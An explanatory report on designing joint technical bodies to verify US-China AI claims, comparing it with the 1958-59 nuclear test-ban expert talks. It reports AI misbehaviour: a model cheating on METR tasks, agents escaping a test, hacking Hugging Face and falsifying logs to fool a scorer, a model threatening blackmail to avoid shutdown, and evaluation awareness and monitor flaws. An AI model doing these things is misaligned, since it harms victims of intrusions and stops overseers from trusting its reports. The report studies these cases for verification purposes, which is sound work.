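# Joint technical bodies for verifying claims about AI: mandates, staffing and deadlock

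## What a joint technical body is and why AI agreements may need one

A joint technical body is a committee or inspectorate that two or more parties with opposed interests staff together to answer technical questions about their own conduct. Governments have set up such bodies to monitor arms treaties, inspect nuclear plants, search grain ships in wartime and manage shared water. Regulators and companies have tried similar arrangements for financial audits and telecoms equipment. The United States and China may need one for artificial intelligence, because they have begun to make each other promises about it but have not said how either could check whether the other keeps them.

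### The US-China talks, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), described an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

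Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in the military use of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign.

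The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article mentions no military understanding. No written statement released after the talks contained one either, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Hours before he met Xi, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reported. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two have not yet decided which operations count as major, according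 to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

The US and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or specific project. The Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. Generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials had run the talks, without support from any institution with technical capacity and authority over the most advanced models.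 That explanation is plausible, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of the change of president, and Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about resuming the talks at all.

Talks resumed in May 2026, after a Trump-Xi summit in Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

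Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest the talks have come to the work of a technical body. Global Times, KJZZ and VOA mention no separate session of the dialogue in their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Public statements up to mid-November did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

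### What there would be to check

A joint body checks claims. A claim here is a checkable statement about an AI system, made by its developer, a government or the system itself. "Our AI is safe" does not qualify because no observation would settle it.

A government that had promised to limit AI training might claim that a particular cluster, a large group of linked chips in a data centre, "runs only inference". Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, whereas training means building or improving a model. Many chips can do either job, so counting them would do little to verify the claim. An inspector would want evidence of what the chips did over time, such as electricity use, traffic between machines and records of the jobs they ran, but a rival could learn something useful from all of this.

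Another claim is that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A model is a large file of numbers. An inspector can compute a short fingerprint of the file at the time of the test and later compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. If anyone has altered the numbers, the two will not match. It is hard to get the second fingerprint from the machines that serve users rather than from a copy kept for inspectors. Even if the fingerprints match, the inspector still doesn't know what instructions, tools and filters the operator has put around the model.

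The third example, and the hardest, is the claim that an AI system's own report about its conduct is true. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can report what they did. Daily Sabah reported that agents built by OpenAI had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Suppose an American agent did the same to a Chinese network. The incident channel might then carry a message that the agent had entered certain servers and no others, and that message might be based partly on the agent's own account. To test it, an inspector would compare it with logs that the agent could not alter. The developer would hold some of those logs, and it has its own reasons to make the incident seem small.

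The Shenzhen understanding does not yet provide a claim to verify. "A human authorised this operation" could become one, but only if the two governments first defined the operation and the authorisation.

### Mandate and staff

The mandate sets out in writing which questions a body may answer and what powers it has to answer them. Those powers may be limited to reading documents that the parties choose to submit, or they may extend to challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects. A careful mandate also separates findings about what the evidence shows from judgements that someone broke a rule. Engineers from hostile states may be able to agree that a meter reading is abnormal even when their governments could not agree to call it a violation.

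Staffing covers who appoints the members, what they know and whether their own governments listen to them. Both countries start with what Asia Society describes as an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models lack power and work outside the agencies that have it. In the United States, the largest pool of testing skill in government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The leading American developers voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

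Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, not an agency. It does no testing itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. Asia Society adds that US officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. A joint body set up now would therefore bring together people who hardly know one another and could not commit their governments to anything.

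### How one member can block a finding

Suppose states A and B agree not to train new models at a list of declared sites. They set up a commission of four engineers, two from each state. The commission works by consensus, which means it adopts nothing if any member objects.

State A claims that the cluster at one site runs only inference. B's engineers see three weeks of steady, near-maximum use in the power records, even in the early morning hours, when few customers send requests. They draft a finding that the records do not fit inference alone. Although the draft does not accuse A of a breach, A's two engineers object, and the commission adopts no finding.

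If the body reaches no decision, a default outcome takes effect. Here the default is that the site keeps running, so the suspected party can veto the finding about itself and lose nothing by doing so.

B then asks for the records of the jobs the cluster ran. A's engineers say they need instructions from their capital, and they postpone the next meeting twice. This is stalling, which means deliberately delaying a body's work by refusing meetings, staff, access or agreement. Some weeks later, a diplomat from A remarks that the records might turn up sooner if B released a shipment of chips it is holding back. This is linkage, which means making cooperation in the body depend on a concession in an unrelated matter. A need not have planned this from the start. Once delay harms B but not A, A can demand something in return for cooperating, and sooner or later somebody in A's trade ministry will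 think of doing so.

The commission's founders could have set a thirty-day deadline. This would have ended the postponements, provided that the default outcome went against the stalling party, for example by letting inspectors enter the site or requiring A to switch the cluster off. They could also have chosen reverse consensus, under which a step goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it. A could then have blocked B's request only if B's own engineers had voted against it too.

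That prevents one abuse but allows another, since B could now file baseless suspicions in order to look around A's data centres. The usual protection is a right of appeal to an outside expert, a court or ministers, though an appeal to ministers returns the question to the people who trade concessions. Publishing dissent is a weaker remedy. If B's engineers may publish their reading of the power records, A can still block the finding but can no longer hide the disagreement. The drawback is that A will think harder before handing over any records.

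The real talks already give the two governments openings to link AI to other disputes. The first session on AI took place inside the trade consultations, and Bessent, who leads the American side in trade, also has an important role in the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings, according to TAG24.

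The Chinese readout of Shenzhen offers some evidence to the contrary. It still promised more cooperation on AI, so Beijing did not, at least in public, make one conditional on the other. But a promise to cooperate commits a government to little, and neither government yet had any inspections it could withhold.

### Joint, neutral and unilateral verification

Two states that want to check each other have alternatives to a joint body. They can use a neutral inspectorate, whose staff work for an outside organisation, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do. They can also rely on national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence used to check compliance.

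National technical means need no one's consent, so the other side cannot stall them, though they are better suited to monitoring missile silos than software. A satellite can photograph a data centre, its cooling plant and its power lines, but it cannot show which model the chips are running. Intercepted messages or a human source might reveal this, but the state that holds the evidence often cannot publish it without losing the source, and its rival can dismiss whatever it does publish.

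A neutral inspectorate prevents a veto inside the committee, since no inspector answers to the suspected party. It still needs that party's permission to enter, and both parties must accept the same organisation as neutral, which China and the United States are unlikely to do. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as Geopolitechs notes, and has proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. Trump's remark about globalist regulation suggests that Washington would oppose either idea. A body with the two governments as its only members avoids the argument over who is neutral because it does not try to be neutral.

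Another attraction of a joint technical body is access to the other country's AI work. Former US officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A seat on an inspection team would presumably give more insight, but the host country can foresee this too. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

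Secrecy is a reason both for and against a joint body. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and the US nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since 2024. Neither government seems likely to open such work to an international staff drawn from dozens of countries. A joint body limits access to one foreign party, with the host's own officials present to control what the visitors see. But that party is the one from which the host most wants to keep its secrets. Secrecy therefore favors a joint body only where the two can agree on a narrow measurement, such as a fingerprint or a power reading, that is enough to check the claim and reveals little else.

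Unlike the alternatives, a joint body produces findings signed by each side's own experts. A government will find it harder to disown a finding that its own engineers helped write than to dismiss a foreign satellite image or accuse an international inspector of bias. Its generals and legislators are also more likely to believe such a finding. A state can combine these arrangements, using its own intelligence to decide which site to ask about and the joint body to get inside.

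## Joint testing of AI systems so far

Experts from two rival states can sign the same finding only if they agree on what they measured. Arms inspectors often had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they detected neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI offers nothing comparable, because methods for examining a model's inner workings have yet to produce evidence that experts generally would accept. Hardware methods for checking how chips are used would at least give inspectors a physical reading. But governments also want to know what a model can do and how it will behave, and competent testers can get very different results on those questions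 even when they are not rivals.

### One model, several scores

In June, METR, a non-profit research group that tests advanced models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). METR records how often a model finishes each of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Models mostly succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

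Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted these attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. When METR discarded them, the estimate was about 71 hours. Discarding them removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

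The three figures come from the same model and the same attempts. They differ because the data don't show whether a model that gets a result by breaking the rules can do the task. A government has reason to count the cheating as failure if it wants to know how much honest engineering work a rival's model could do, but as skill if it fears what the model might break into. If a treaty had capped models at a horizon of 24 hours, Sol would have been within the cap under METR's usual rule and over it under either of the others. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

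The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. This software, called a harness, passes the task to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long records, using features that OpenAI designed.

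Before Astra came out, two OpenAI researchers objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. They said OpenAI's own products don't work this way. With those two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the only like-for-like comparison between companies, but now publishes both scores, labelled.

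A joint body could easily copy this labelling, but the labels are often dropped when scores are reported elsewhere. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with a score of 7.8 per cent for Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

Testers also disagree about whether a test measures anything useful. In July 2025 the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised "scheming" evaluations, which look for signs that a model will secretly misbehave. It found that many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led people to exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In the best-known case, a model from Anthropic threatened to expose a fictional man's affair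 unless he dropped his plan to shut it down. Anthropic's researchers had closed off its other options one by one until it did so. Defenders of these tests reply that they show what a model can do under pressure, even if they do not show how often it would do it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used the criticism to accuse testers of chasing headlines. A government that wanted to stall a joint body could find respectable experts to cite against almost any behavioural test.

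Agents make agreement even harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that each step from testing a model alone, to testing it with its tools, to testing several agents together adds new sources of variation (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Evaluation awareness and self-reports

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, and the testers would then record the good behaviour as a finding.

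METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR also found the model's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would therefore probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

A clean test result is hard to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI has built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards and that Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may be better at recognising such a test. The score does not show which, and a rival government would have little reason to assume that Astra behaves better. METR argues that testing before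 release cannot settle the question, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Asking the model does not solve the problem, because the logs that an inspector would use to check its answer may also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym when they escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents had worked on ways to falsify those records, because they wrongly assumed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the records contained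 false entries. The ones the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

To remedy this, the investigators compared the agents' activity records with the messages the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the activity records for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, though gaps in individual records left them with only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. OpenAI had supplied both records in this case, but an inspector could check an agent's account of an intrusion in much the same way, using the victim's logs as the second record.

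The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. American and Chinese inspectors with as many logs to analyze would first have to agree on whose model to use.

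### Government institutes and competing companies

No joint AI test so far has included a partner that wanted the test to fail. The government institutes that have tested models together belong to friendly countries, and they depend on companies that volunteer. The American institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements the first of their kind. In late 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

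CyberScoop reported that the two institutes' work with OpenAI covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and later extended to the company's agents. OpenAI said the American institute's work produced insights into two new vulnerabilities. The company had good reason to welcome such findings, since it could fix the vulnerabilities and take some credit for openness.

A wider network of government institutes, whose founding members did not include China, has run exercises in which several institutes test the same model. Its members learned that seemingly minor choices, such as how to translate a prompt or whether a person or another model grades the answer, could change the results. They had to work on a common method before they could compare results, even though none of them stood to lose from the outcome.

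The closest thing to a joint test by rivals was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, each company chose and ran its own tests and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with them. The companies published their results in separate posts on the same day in August.

Each company criticised the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but it reported worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. The Claude models did very well on some subsets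 of the tests for scheming and very badly on others.

This shows that competitors can inspect each other's products and publish unflattering results. The arrangement also avoided most of the difficulties of running a joint body. Each company published separately, so the two never had to agree on a finding. Neither faced a penalty based on the results, and both had released newer models by the time they published. They also operate under the same government, and both wanted to look careful.

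### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came closer to an inspection, because something had gone wrong and OpenAI, the company under examination, had reason to limit the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its internal investigation and invited METR and Redwood to assess for themselves how the agents had behaved. METR took no payment for the work.

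OpenAI chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May and the later part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repairing them.

The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned twice and spent a total of six days there. For the first two visits they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out gaps in the data, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a fuller set of 1,196 records, which led them to substantially expand and revise their report. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less detailed report, and readers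 might never have known that it was less complete.

They still could not run the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that outside experts lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

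The two reports came out on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reports differ in emphasis on motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to solve their test tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. They had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. A joint commission that had to issue one text would have had to argue over such differences, but with two separate reports nobody had to resolve them.

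OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it had not, except where the text noted otherwise. They did change the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood acknowledged that their drafting was also influenced by concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Readers can't tell what that concern changed, because such changes aren't marked as redactions.

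Terms differed even between the same partners. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI for a separate review of the system that monitors its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched the faults in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

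METR's test of Sol in June had given OpenAI more formal power. Under the non-disclosure agreement, the company had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and no conclusions were changed. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

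### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them, Reuters reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. In a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

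Negotiations followed, and as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. To judge the risk, outsiders need some of the information that companies regard as trade secrets, so the two sides can still disagree about what to publish even if a company promises to redact only confidential material. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it kept the right to approve reports by newcomers. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

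Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter opposes such commercial ties. In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers the same level of access as employees, which is closer to the September promise. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that six people could audit a leading laboratory, and thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents.

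OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work on the models' internals is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

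According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They cannot read its internal Slack messages, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to freely. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approves the individual members of their teams.

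Apollo's terms contain a useful rule for disagreements. Apollo may publish something it has learned from conversations with employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo may also describe any redactions, which OpenAI may not request merely because a finding is unfavourable.

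The rule helps only if employees are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before it finalised the contracts, for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

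When talks over access stall, the company benefits by default because the evaluators still have no access. They can complain publicly, which had some influence after the summer of 2026, but they cannot require the company to let them in. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that an international verification authority supply full-time auditors to the companies that pose the greatest risk. The proposal follows the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The commission can require access because a plant needs its licence to operate. No national or joint body yet has similar power over an AI laboratory.

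## Scientists and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1990

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about access when they began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted a working control system before they signed anything, and the Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies. The two governments therefore asked their scientists how much they could learn from instruments. The scientists reached agreement in 1958 but were in dispute by 1959. In 1988, scientists from the two countries ended a related dispute by measuring two nuclear explosions together.

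### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused technical talks because he thought the question was political and suspected a delaying tactic. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower refused political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. Khrushchev gave way, and on 1 July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva.

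The Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought it would show whether a treaty was feasible (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Moscow sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists, and the State Department sent three junior observers.

The experts considered tests in the air and at sea fairly easy to identify. Deep underground tests were harder, because only their seismic waves reach distant instruments and earthquakes make seismic waves too. The experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves to distinguish the two. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, it first moves down at some of them. The experts agreed that at least five stations needed a clear signal for this method to work.

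The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion that the system had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts, supplemented by existing earthquake stations. Western scientists replied that a host country could disguise an explosion as an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own stations. They calculated that the system would need about 650 posts to identify explosions of one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

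The conference resolved this by adopting a less demanding goal. The Western side suggested designing the system for five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. According to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by Scoville, a CIA scientist who took part, the Soviets accepted the Western number shortly before the conference ended. The system would have put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with about 30 specialists. The experts expected it to identify 90 per cent of five-kiloton events, leaving 20 to 100 a year that would need inspection.

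In *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, written during the conference, Scoville (1958) told a colleague which disputes he thought were scientific. He called the seismic dispute "a real scientific difference of opinion", since the Soviets had their own data from chemical explosions. He considered their resistance to collecting radioactive debris by aircraft political, and they had little data to support it. They held up that item for several weeks, apparently waiting for instructions from Moscow, before agreeing to let the host country's aircraft carry foreign observers. They gave way much faster on sound waves. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from nuclear tests and showed that the Soviet detection ranges were too long, and the Soviets then accepted the shorter ranges with minor changes.

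The conference ended on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed its conclusion that supervising a ban was technically possible. He thought this conclusion was even more important because the Soviet experts agreed with it.

But the seismic estimates rested on a single underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada called Rainier. The experts had also not decided who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event inspected. The Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member, including the country under suspicion.

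### The 1959 working group

In October 1958 the United States exploded several more bombs underground in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. American seismologists concluded from the recordings that they had overestimated the magnitude of the earlier Rainier test. If explosions made weaker signals than the experts had assumed, many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the Geneva system could identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five.

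James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, was more cautious in private. He told officials in Washington that the new data were much better than Rainier's but that further tests might move the estimates in either direction, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The officials decided they had to reopen the question. The Soviets refused for months to consider the new data, but in November they sent their scientists back to Geneva for Technical Working Group 2.

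The group began by arguing about its mandate. Fisk had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated those estimates as binding and told the Americans that their joint report, unlike the Bible, was not open to many interpretations.

He used the report to reject the American instruments. The Hardtack recordings came from a standard seismograph, the Benioff, which did not exactly match the specification agreed in 1958. The Soviets said this made the data irrelevant. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met the specification, and his colleague Harold Brown added that the standard Soviet model performed worse than the Benioff.

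The delegations also disagreed over which readings to count. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the Earth's mantle spreads them out. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out the stations in this "shadow zone" as unreliable, along with two in California that had given unusually low readings. He got an average magnitude of 5.1 for the largest explosion, Blanca, while the Americans used every station and got 4.8. John Tukey, an American mathematician, said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". The testers of one AI model similarly got different scores depending on how they treated its cheating.

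From such averages each side derived a formula for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons. Barth gives both:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The Americans put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at 3.65, and the Soviets put it at 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so even a small difference in magnitude greatly changes the number of earthquakes stronger than the explosion. The Americans estimated that number at 25,000 a year, while the Soviets estimated 7,400 and later 3,000. In 1958 the two sides had agreed on 10,000.

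The Americans then explained how a country might cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that if a bomb were set off in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of being crushed. This "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. The British had exploded small TNT charges in cavities that summer, and their results seemed to support Latter. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets eventually admitted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

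Inspection raised the same difficulty as in 1958. The Soviets wanted to inspect only events that showed positive signs of an explosion, and the Western scientists said no such signs were known. The Soviets also wanted to exclude any event that the stations could not locate to within 200 square kilometres, but by then the Americans believed the typical uncertainty was closer to 2,000 square kilometres.

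The group could not write a joint statement. It produced a record of its proceedings with four annexes. One listed agreed improvements to the system, and the other three gave the Soviet, British and American views. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and announced that the American pause in testing would lapse at the end of the year, but promised to give notice before any test.

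### How far the split was political

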